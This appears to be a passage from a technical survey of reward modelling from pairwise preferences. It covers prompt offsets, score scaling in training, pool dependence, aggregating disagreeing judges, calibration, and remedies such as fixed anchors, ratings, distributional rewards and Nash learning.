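A fixed cutoff for training data is risky because it can select responses for their prompts rather than their quality. In the example with accuracy and topic, a cutoff of 3 keeps the answer about the sky and drops the medical one if $b=0$, but keeps both if $b=2$. A developer can avoid this by keeping the top few responses to each prompt, but this also keeps bad responses when a prompt has no good ones. For refusals and safety filters, the separate calibration step that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends needs its own labels, such as which responses were unsafe.

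*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) shows a safer way to average scores. In one experiment, a newly trained reward model picked the best of eight responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model scored the choice. The researchers compared the average score with the average over all eight candidates, which is what a random pick would score on average. This comparison removes the prompt offset. They then expressed the improvement over a rival method as a percentage of the rival's gain over random picking, so doubling every score would not change the result either. However, the result describes only an improvement relative to these candidates.

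Averaging also gives more influence to prompts with wide gaps. Suppose one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, another fixes spelling errors on two prompts, and 99% of judges prefer each fix. The second model gains 9.2 in total and the first gains 4.6, so the model that fixes spelling gets the higher average score.

### Offsets and scaling in training

For penalised training, the effects in the table follow from the objective. Replace the score $r(x,y)$ with $k\,r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $k$ is positive. The developer now maximises

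$$\mathbb{E}\big[k\,r(x,y)+c(x)\big]-\alpha D = k\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\frac{\alpha}{k}D\Big)+\mathbb{E}[c(x)],$$

where $D$ is the average divergence from the reference policy. The last term is the same for every language model, because training does not change the prompts. The factor $k$ outside the bracket does not affect which model is best. What remains is the original objective with its penalty divided by $k$.

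In the colour example, red scored 0.31 higher than blue, and training with $\alpha=0.1$ multiplied the odds of red over blue by 22. Doubling the gap or lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 raises this factor to about 490. The larger values of N studied by Pukdee and colleagues widen the gaps, so a developer who raises N may unintentionally weaken the penalty. Rescaling the scores corrects this only if all gaps have stretched by the same factor. If they have stretched more on some prompts than on others, the penalty is effectively weaker on those prompts.

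Some training methods remove the offset in another way. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt from the current language model and gives response $i$ the training signal

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Adding a constant to all the scores changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, and multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes both in proportion, so the signal stays the same. But the signal does depend on the other responses sampled from the current model, because each response is now compared with those. A response that scores 2 gets a positive signal in a group with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a negative one in a group with scores of 2, 3 and 4.

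In this normalisation, subtracting the mean changes the signal for an individual response, but on average over many groups it leaves the direction of the update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Two responses that score 2.00 and 2.02 receive signals of −1 and +1, and so do two that score 0 and 10. The division therefore removes any information the gaps contained about which prompts matter more, and a difference that is mostly noise can have as much influence as a real one.

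### A higher average score can lose

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example where average score and win rate disagree even though the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. It uses the three responses from the blue-sky example, with scores of 0 for B, 0.69 for C and 2.20 for A. A language model free to write any response should always write A, which has the highest score and beats both others. But suppose training can only produce models that write B exactly twice as often as A. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy can impose roughly this kind of restriction.

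Two of the possible models are:

- a mixed model, which writes B two thirds of the time and A one third, with an average score of 0.73
- a steady model, which always writes C, with an average score of 0.69

The mixed model has the highest average score of all the permitted models. Yet C beats B two times in three and A two times in eleven, so the steady model's chance of winning is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{11}=\frac{50}{99}\approx 0.505.$$

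The margin is tiny, but it is larger with other numbers. Say B, C and A have strengths of 1, 5 and 1,000, and the score is the logarithm of the strength. The mixed model then has a higher average score than the steady model, 2.30 against 1.61, but the steady model wins 56% of the time.

The disagreement arises because an average score includes the full size of each lead, while a win counts the same however large the gap. Which model is better depends on what the gaps mean. If A's large lead reflects a large benefit to users, an occasional A may be worth many poor answers. But the lead may only reflect that judges rarely make mistakes about A, in which case there is no reason to value it so highly.

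### The average of two judges

Procaccia and colleagues prove that when judges disagree, no training method can guarantee that the learned score is the average of their individual scores. For any training algorithm and any size of error, there are two judges whose average scores differ from the learned ones by more than that error, even with the best choice of offset. This holds with only two responses, unlimited data, and judges who each follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

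A small calculation shows where the information disappears. Two equally common judges compare A with B, and the records show A winning 75% of the time. All of these pairs of judges produce that figure:

| First judge's gap | Second judge's gap | Their chances of preferring A | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% and 75% | 1.10 |
| 2.20 | 0.41 | 90% and 60% | 1.30 |
| 4.60 | 0.04 | 99% and 51% | 2.32 |
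| 13.82 | 0.00 | 99.9999% and 50.0001% | 6.91 |

Every row has the same records, so an algorithm must return the same gap for each, but the true average has no upper limit. Once a judge almost always chooses A, a stronger preference hardly changes the verdicts.

With two equally common judges, the response that wins more of the direct comparisons at least has the higher average score, but this is not always true with three. If two judges put A ahead by 2 and the third puts B ahead by 10, A wins 59% of comparisons, but its average score is 2 lower than B's.

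The theorem assumes that the data do not record which judge gave which verdict. A developer who kept the judges' identities and collected enough verdicts from each could fit a separate score for each judge and average the scores. Procaccia and colleagues also note that earlier positive results on mixtures of judges do not contradict theirs, because those results require more alternatives. A typical reward dataset has one anonymous verdict per pair, so neither exception applies to it.

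### Is the correct order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to identify good responses, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward is enough, and the gaps between its scores need not be meaningful. They call this requirement *order consistency*, meaning that a truly better response must always have the higher learned score.

On this basis, they propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry training. A classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning serve as the score. With enough data, the classifier learns the pool win rate, so the score explicitly depends on which responses are in the pool. In the sky example with equal shares, A's score would be 1.04 and B's −0.79. If A made up 80% of the pool, the scores would be 0.29 and −1.63. The gap between them changes from 1.84 to 1.92 even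 though the judges are perfectly consistent. A stays ahead in both cases, so these changes are harmless if only the order matters.

The argument is convincing for picking the best of N responses, but it has two problems beyond that use. First, the condition Sun and colleagues state also covers the order of responses to different prompts, which same-prompt comparisons cannot establish. Second, a transformation that preserves the order of responses can reverse the order of language models by average score. In the example with the mixed and the steady model, replacing each score with the probability of beating B gives 0.50 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.90 for A. The order of the three responses is the same, but the steady model now has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.63.

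Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this objection. No algorithm that receives only verdicts on pairs of responses can always find the most preferred language model among those that training can reach. If a model could give the best response to every prompt, knowing how the responses to each prompt rank would be enough. When improving on one prompt means getting worse on another, the developer also has to know which change matters more. There is some evidence that such trade-offs occur: in one run of direct preference optimisation, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples was higher than at the start.

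Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that gap sizes also affect how fast training works. Their measure, the *reward variance*, is the variance of the scores of the language model's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses, so prompt offsets cancel. When the variance is low, the scores barely distinguish one response from another. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing all gaps by 10 therefore divides the variance by 100 and multiplies this lower bound by about 4.6.

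As a result, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a language model more slowly than one that ranks most pairs wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues confirmed that accuracy alone does not determine how well training goes. In some cases, training on a substitute reward worked better than training on the true one, because the substitute had a higher variance. Razin and colleagues normalised the reward models' scores first, so overall scale does not explain the results.

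They also prove that a reward model can distinguish well among one language model's responses but poorly among another's. The pool of responses used for comparison may be one cause. Under the percentile formula for best-of-N pairs, the scores of responses at the 98th and 99th percentiles of the pool differ by only 0.01 at N = 2. A language model much stronger than the pool would produce mostly responses at these high percentiles, so the scores would give it little to learn from.

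Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether there is a true numerical reward to recover. They argue that if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear whether a score means anything beyond the order it gives. They therefore judge a selection method by its win rate against a reference model, and a reward model by how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order. If that error is small, choosing the best of N responses with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate.

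A small ordering error also does not guarantee a high average reward. Suppose one response in a thousand is disastrous, but the reward model ranks it first. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain it, so the ordering error is tiny, but best-of-32 selection picks it 3.2% of the time. This lowers the win rate by at most 3.2 percentage points, but if the disaster is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary bad answer, it dominates the average. Someone who cares about such cases needs a measure of how much worse one response is than another, even if comparisons cannot provide it. The win rate is also relative to the reference model's responses.

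### What calibration can establish

If the judges' choices follow the scores, a response that scores 0.85 higher than another should win 70% of the time. Predictions that match the observed frequencies are *calibrated*. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) used the RewardBench 2 benchmark to test whether reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss are calibrated. Each prompt in the benchmark has four responses, one of which is correct.

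They used the Plackett-Luce model to convert the four scores into each response's probability of being the best, then sorted these probabilities into ten bins. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference, over the bins, between the predicted probability and the share of responses that were correct. (The formula in their appendix divides each score by the sum of the four, which is right only if "score" means the exponential of the reward model's output. With raw outputs, a prompt offset would change the probabilities.) They left out the benchmark's category of prompts with several correct answers.

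Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate. The two were most closely related for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and least closely for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, whereas a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

The benchmark tests choices among four responses with a fixed correct answer, so it does not measure whether a 70% prediction matches the views of 70% of judges. A reward model can also have low calibration error without giving useful scores. If it gave all four responses the same score, it would predict 25% for each, and its calibration error would be zero because exactly a quarter of the responses are correct.

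A model can be well calibrated on pairs and still misjudge which of several responses is likely to be best. Thies and colleagues give an example with three responses whose six possible rankings are equally common. A model assigns a probability of 1/3 to one ranking, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the others. It correctly predicts an even chance for every pair, but gives the response at the top of the first ranking a 42% chance of being best, when the true figure is 33%. When judges disagree, calibration can also change with the pool. The scores fitted to equal shares of the three colours predict that red beats blue 58% of the time. The true figure is 40%, and a test containing mostly red and blue would reveal the error.

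Calibration on pairs also cannot reveal a wrong prompt offset, which could still raise a dangerous answer's score above the threshold for sending it to a user.

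## Ways to fix or remove the reference point

Weighting near-duplicates and reshaping the pool for best-of-N pairs both change the responses that a score is measured against. Other remedies freeze those responses, replace comparisons with ratings, or change what the model outputs:

| Remedy | Input | Output | Dependence it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors | One response and a frozen set of others | Number of anchors beaten | Changes in the pool over time | The choice of anchors |
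| Ratings | One response | Average rating | Pool shares and the prompt offset | Differences between judges' scales |
| Score distributions | One response | A range of scores | Some conflicts between pairs | The prompt offset, and the pool if conflicts persist |
| Two-input preference models | Two responses | Probability that one beats the other | Pool shares, if verdicts are steady | Sampling error |

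### Fixed anchors

A developer can sample a few responses to each prompt, store them as anchors, and have a judge compare every new response with all of them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, score a response $y$ by the number of anchors $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that it beats:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ beats } a_k\,].$$

Scores run from 0 to 0.8 with the main settings, $n = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The judge is a language model that reads two responses and writes an analysis before picking one.

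On average, the score is proportional to the response's win rate against the model that wrote the anchors. All responses to a prompt are compared with the same anchors, so unbalanced pairing is no longer a problem, and later changes in the pool cannot affect the score. The score still depends on the choice of anchors. In the example with five judges and three colours, blue scores higher than red if the anchors are half red and half blue, but red scores higher if a third of the anchors are green.

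Wang and colleagues used this score to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often its answers beat those of GPT-4 on two benchmarks. All the reward models in this comparison had 8 billion parameters:

| Training signal | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Judge's probability that the response beats one from the current model | 35.8 | 7.8 |
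| Wins against the other responses in the group | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Wins against fixed anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 |

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 came from counting wins instead of using the judge's probability. Freezing the opponents helped only a little (compare the third and fourth rows). With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the anchors did slightly worse than the group on AlpacaEval 2 (35.8% against 36.4%) and slightly better on Arena-Hard v2 (9.8% against 8.8%).

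Wang and colleagues avoid drawing anchors from the current model, because those anchors would improve along with it. The same response might beat six of eight anchors early in training but only three later. A model compared with its own samples also wins half the time on average, however much it improves. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so an equal drop in every response's score does not affect training, but a change in the gaps between scores does.

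Frozen anchors can become too easy to beat. If all the responses in a group beat all the anchors, they all score 0.8, and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. If each response has an independent 99% chance of beating each anchor, a group of eight responses wins all 64 comparisons on 53% of prompts. If the group loses one comparison, the losing response gets a training signal of −2.65 and the others each get +0.38, so a single mistaken verdict can determine the update.

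Adding more anchors from the same model does not solve this. Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and that performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256, perhaps because the anchors were too similar. A developer can switch to stronger anchors, but the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones unless the judge scores some responses against both sets.

The method also needs many comparisons. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons per prompt, or 512 with eight votes each, while comparing the eight responses with one another takes 28. Using eight anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of responses only when there are more than 17 responses.

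### Ratings instead of comparisons

Judges can also rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 5, and the reward model can learn to predict the rating. Let $u(y,z)$ be the rating that judge $z$ gives to response $y$. For one prompt, the usual loss is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[(r(y)-u(y,z))^2\big].$$

Each score appears in only one term of the sum. The pool share $\pi(y)$ weights that term but doesn't change the score that minimises it, which is the average rating $\mathbb{E}_z[u(y,z)]$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for responses that are equally common. The argument extends to other shares if the same mix of judges rates every response and the model can give each response its own score. Ratings also fix the prompt offset, because adding a constant to the scores makes the predictions worse.

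Suppose two of the five judges rate red 5, green 3 and blue 1, and the other three rate blue 5, red 4 and green 1. The averages are 4.4 for red, 3.4 for blue and 1.8 for green, and removing green does not change the other two averages. Red comes first even though three of the five judges prefer blue, because the average reflects how strongly each judge feels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons that omit the hidden context. Even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair, Bradley-Terry scores can put two responses in the wrong order. Ratings give more weight to extreme opinions than comparisons do, which would help the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be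 dangerous.

The average is meaningful only if judges use the scale in the same way, and telling them to rate from 1 to 5 does not define a 3. Suppose a strict judge would give A a 2 and B a 3, while a lenient judge would give them a 4 and a 5. Both prefer B, but if the lenient judge rates only A and the strict judge rates only B, A gets the higher rating. Averaging many ratings from randomly assigned judges would cancel such differences, but most responses receive only a few. A judge's standard may also shift with the quality of the responses they have just read, so the menu can affect ratings too. For example, the audio raters marked an output down after hearing it beside a better one.

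### Combining ratings with comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators saw two responses to a prompt, rated each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. They consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so comparisons can pick up differences that a five-point scale misses. Since annotators saw both responses in the same task, the ratings may also depend on which responses were paired.

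The annotators often disagreed about which output was better or by how much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their raw agreement was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it hides the disagreement that causes menu dependence.

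They trained several reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher:

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

A further step raised the combined model's score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard as of 1 October 2024.

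The weighted method multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, clear or strong preference. This has the same effect as repeating strong preferences in the data. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, half the labels strongly favour A and half slightly favour B. Ordinary training gives A and B equal scores, while weighted training scores A 1.10 higher, as if A had won 75% of the time.

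The combined model's accuracy on RewardBench does not show that its scores are absolute, because RewardBench does not test the prompt offsets. The model's last stage of training uses only comparisons, which do not hold those offsets at the values learned from the ratings.

### Learning from users' reactions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, inferred ratings from real conversations with chatbots instead of asking people for them. An AI model classified each user's next message by what it revealed about the previous answer. The four levels were explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. After discarding messages with no clear signal, the team had 186,000 labelled responses.

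Their method, *ordinal regression*, uses the order of the levels but does not assume that the steps between them are equal. For each of the three boundaries $k$, the reward model predicts the probability $P_k$ that the label $\ell$ is above $k$. The loss for one response is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\ell>k)\log P_k+\mathbf{1}(\ell\le k)\log(1-P_k)\Big],$$

and the score is $R = 1 + P_1 + P_2 + P_3$, the expected level. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Adding the probabilities does treat the steps as equal, so an average score still depends on how the levels are numbered.

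This data contains no pairs, so there is no comparison distribution. Scores for different prompts share a scale, since each predicts how satisfied a user will be. But users may judge an answer against their own expectations or other chatbots they have tried. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The scores are therefore based on users who chose to react, who may differ from other users.

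The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, where the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 95.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style and length mislead a reward model, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. It was also clearly better at predicting whether users would react positively or negatively. This result is more direct evidence that scores are comparable across prompts, although the test favours a model trained on the same kind of label.

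Users can also react unfairly, such as by complaining when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 labels that reflected such complaints. Without the corrections, their smaller model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was right was 28.5% instead of 90.4%.

### Labels for acceptable and unacceptable responses

Rho and Lee gave their threshold a known meaning by letting simulated labellers reject both responses. The HelpSteer2 annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those judgments from training, which removed direct evidence about which responses were unacceptable.

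*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds quality labels to ordinary comparisons. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. If $p_w(s)$ and $p_l(s)$ are the probabilities of rating $s$ for the winner and the loser, training maximises the probability that the winner's rating is higher:

$$\sum_s p_w(s)\sum_{s'<s}p_l(s').$$

Ratings on a fixed scale can still depend on what each response was compared with. Training on comparisons alone pushes winners towards the top of the scale and losers towards the bottom, so the clearest of three dangerous medical answers could get a high rating. The quality labels "good", "normal" and "bad" prevent this by steering each response towards the part of the scale that matches its label. Developers can reduce the cost of labelling by mixing labelled and unlabelled pairs.

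Adding the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. Most of these tests measure whether the model picks the better response, so they provide little evidence about whether "good" means the same for every prompt. Judges can also disagree about where "bad" ends, though three broad labels leave less room for disagreement than a fine scale.

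### Score distributions

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to measure hidden context, trains on ordinary comparisons but gives each response a range of scores. In one version, response $y$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_y$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

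where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response gets a large standard deviation if its results vary more than a single score can explain.

The extra parameter can resolve some conflicts between pairs. In the colour example, no single scores can match the judges' preferences, but the following distributions nearly do:

| Colour | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.253 | 1 |
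| Red | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Green | 0 | 0.0001 |

They predict that blue beats each of the other colours 60% of the time and that red almost always beats green. Since this fits every pair, green's share of the pool no longer matters. But the normal version cannot fit a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean always has a better than even chance of winning. With such a cycle, the pool affects the fit again.

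The prompt offset also remains. Adding a constant to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves the predictions unchanged. Another version assigns probabilities to a list of possible scores, but its loss uses only the order of the scores, so their numerical values are arbitrary.

A developer also has to decide how to turn a distribution into a ranking. Blue has the highest mean, but its 1st percentile is −2.07, far below red's. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this cautious choice on jailbreak prompts, using models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data:

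| Score used | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal version, 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| List version, mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| List version, 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The distributions reduced jailbreaks only when combined with caution. Their means alone did worse than an ordinary score. Caution suits safety, where the two criteria conflict over harmful answers, but it would also penalise advice about the Pell Grant, because that advice matters greatly to some students and annoys others.

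### Predicting the winner of a pair

A two-input preference model reads both responses and predicts the probability that one beats the other, without having to derive it from two separate scores. The loss for each pair is lowest when the prediction equals the true win probability, and the model can achieve this for every pair at once. The comparison distribution changes only how much each pair counts towards the total loss. In the colour example, the model should predict that blue beats red 60% of the time whether green makes up none of the pool or most of it.

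*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* therefore concludes that developers can add comparisons from an updated language model to the existing preference model, whereas they have to refit a reward model because its target may have changed. The paper also acknowledges that with limited data or an imperfect network, the preference model's predictions still depend on which pairs the judges compared. If the training data contains few comparisons of blue with red, the model has to infer the result from similar pairs.

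This remedy works only if the verdicts do not depend on the pool. They do depend on it when the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected response is drawn independently. With N = 4, the response at the 90th percentile of the original pool has a recorded win rate of 85% against the one at the 50th percentile. In the stronger pool, the rate for the same pair is 99.5%. A two-input model would learn both rates correctly, so its predictions would depend on the pool. It would also learn any shift in the judges' preferences caused by the other responses the judges were shown.

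Ranking responses takes more work without individual scores. Comparing every pair takes 28 predictions for 8 responses and 2,016 for 64. If the preferences contain a cycle, the predictions may not produce a ranking.

### Training without scores

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains a language model directly on these predictions. It treats training as a game between two language models, in which a model's payoff is its probability of writing the preferred response. The goal is a model that no other permitted model beats more than half the time:

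$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice that neither player can improve on while the other keeps to theirs. At each training step, the current model and an opponent both answer a prompt. The preference model predicts the probability that the current model's answer wins. Training makes that answer more likely if this probability is above one half and less likely if it is below. A separate penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference policy.

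The method the paper recommends uses a blend of the current model and the reference policy as the opponent. The paper proves that an idealised version of this method converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. After $T$ updates, the divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\tau = 0.1$, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The proof assumes exact win probabilities. It also assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a real language model.

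The paper tested the method on summaries of online posts, with a larger language model judging the results. These are the win rates against a model trained on ordinary reward scores:

| Opponent during training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The starting model only | 14.8 |
| The current model only | 48.9 |
| A blend with a weight of one eighth on the starting model | 59.8 |

Training against the starting model resembles using fixed anchors, and here it did badly. The resulting model beat the starting model 94.3% of the time, so it may have had too little left to learn from that opponent. The anchor method in *RRC* worked better in its own tests, but the two studies used different tasks and training methods. The Nash paper also says its experiment does not establish which approach is better, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

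### The link to maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that, without a penalty or limit, Nash learning implements a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. The rule chooses a lottery, which assigns each option a probability, so that no other lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. An option that beats every other by a majority gets a probability of one. Blue therefore wins in the colour example, whether or not green is available.

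Copies of a response do not affect the total probability of each kind of response. Consider the example with three types of judge, in which adding a copy of the third response changed which response scored highest:

| Response | Win rate without the copy | Win rate with the copy | Probability in the maximal lottery, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.51 | 42% |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.53 | 15% |
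| Third | 0.47 | 0.48 | 42%, shared between any copies |

The third response has a large share of the lottery despite its low win rate because it beats the first response in direct comparisons. A developer who wants one consistently good answer may dislike this, but it prevents any single response from beating the lottery more than half the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with a related self-play method on the same artificial colour data as in their reward-model experiment. The model answered blue almost every time, whether or not the data included green. With three judges whose preferences formed a cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas training on reward scores had settled on one colour. These results confirm the theory in a real network, but only for one-word answers.

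*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the equilibrium can change more gradually than the top-scoring response when the population of judges changes. In its example of a near-perfect cycle, a tiny change in the mix of judges switches the top-scoring response but barely alters the equilibrium probabilities. However, with only two responses and no penalty, the equilibrium also switches completely when the majority changes sides.

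### A bound for every comparison distribution

Nash learning also limits distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ describes how reliably users' choices follow their utilities. The bound is 2.3 at $\beta = 4.6$, which is the best any method can guarantee from one comparison per user when there are many responses. At $\beta = 10$ it is 5.0, while the three-response construction with ordinary reward training loses a factor of 220.

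The proof relies on a relation between win probability and average utility $U$:

$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14\,U(y)-\ell\,U(z)\Big), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

The Nash model wins at least half the time against every permitted model, including the best model, the one with the highest average utility. If $y$ is the Nash model and $z$ is the best model, the left side is at least zero. The best model's utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash model's, which is the bound. This argument doesn't depend on how often judges compared each pair, so the bound holds for any comparison distribution that gives every pair some chance of being compared. It also holds for any reference policy and distance limit.

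In the three-response construction, the trained model could in practice produce only X or Y. Ordinary training led it to produce Y because of comparisons with Z, whereas Nash learning leads it to produce X because X wins most direct comparisons with Y.

With finite data, the guarantee weakens when some responses are rare. The theorem's error term shrinks only once the number of comparisons is well above $1/\mu_{\min}^2$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest response's share of the pool. For 1,000 equally common responses, that means well over a million comparisons for a single prompt. Real preference models need far fewer because they generalise between similar texts and prompts, but the theorem does not cover errors in that generalisation.

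### Testing a reward model by refitting it

A developer can test for menu dependence by training the reward model again on a different pool and checking whether the score gaps change:

1. Choose a fixed set of test pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt.
2. Build two training sets with the same prompts and number of comparisons but different pools, for example by halving the share of responses from one language model. Reweighting the loss can have the same effect.
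3. Train several reward models on each set, with different random seeds and, if the sets are subsamples, different random draws.
4. Compare the average gap for each test pair between the two sets.

The repeated runs are necessary because two reward models trained on the same data will also disagree somewhat. Suppose the developer trains $S$ models on each set. For one test pair, let $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$ be the average gaps and $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ the variances between runs. An estimate of the squared shift caused by the pool is

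$$(\bar g_1-\bar g_2)^2-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{S}.$$

If the pool has no effect, the average of this over the test pairs should be about zero. In the colour example, raising green's share from zero to a third moves the gap between red and blue by 0.72. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4, five runs on each set give the difference a standard error of 0.25, which is small enough to detect a shift of that size.

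A shift matters less if all score gaps grow by the same factor, because the order of responses stays the same and the developer can rescale the scores. A shift caused by poor coverage in one of the sets should shrink as both sets grow. A shift that persists with more data suggests misspecification, a network with too little capacity, or verdicts that depend on the pool. Training a two-input preference model on the same sets would help separate these causes, because its predictions should move less if the conflict between pairs is the main problem.

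The closest published experiments are small or measure something else. Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed one colour from artificial data. Procaccia and colleagues added near-duplicates to a simulated dataset. Pukdee and colleagues reshaped pools of real model outputs, but measured accuracy rather than changes in score gaps. None of these groups refitted a full-sized reward model on human comparisons and compared the changes in score gaps on fixed pairs with the variation between runs. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.
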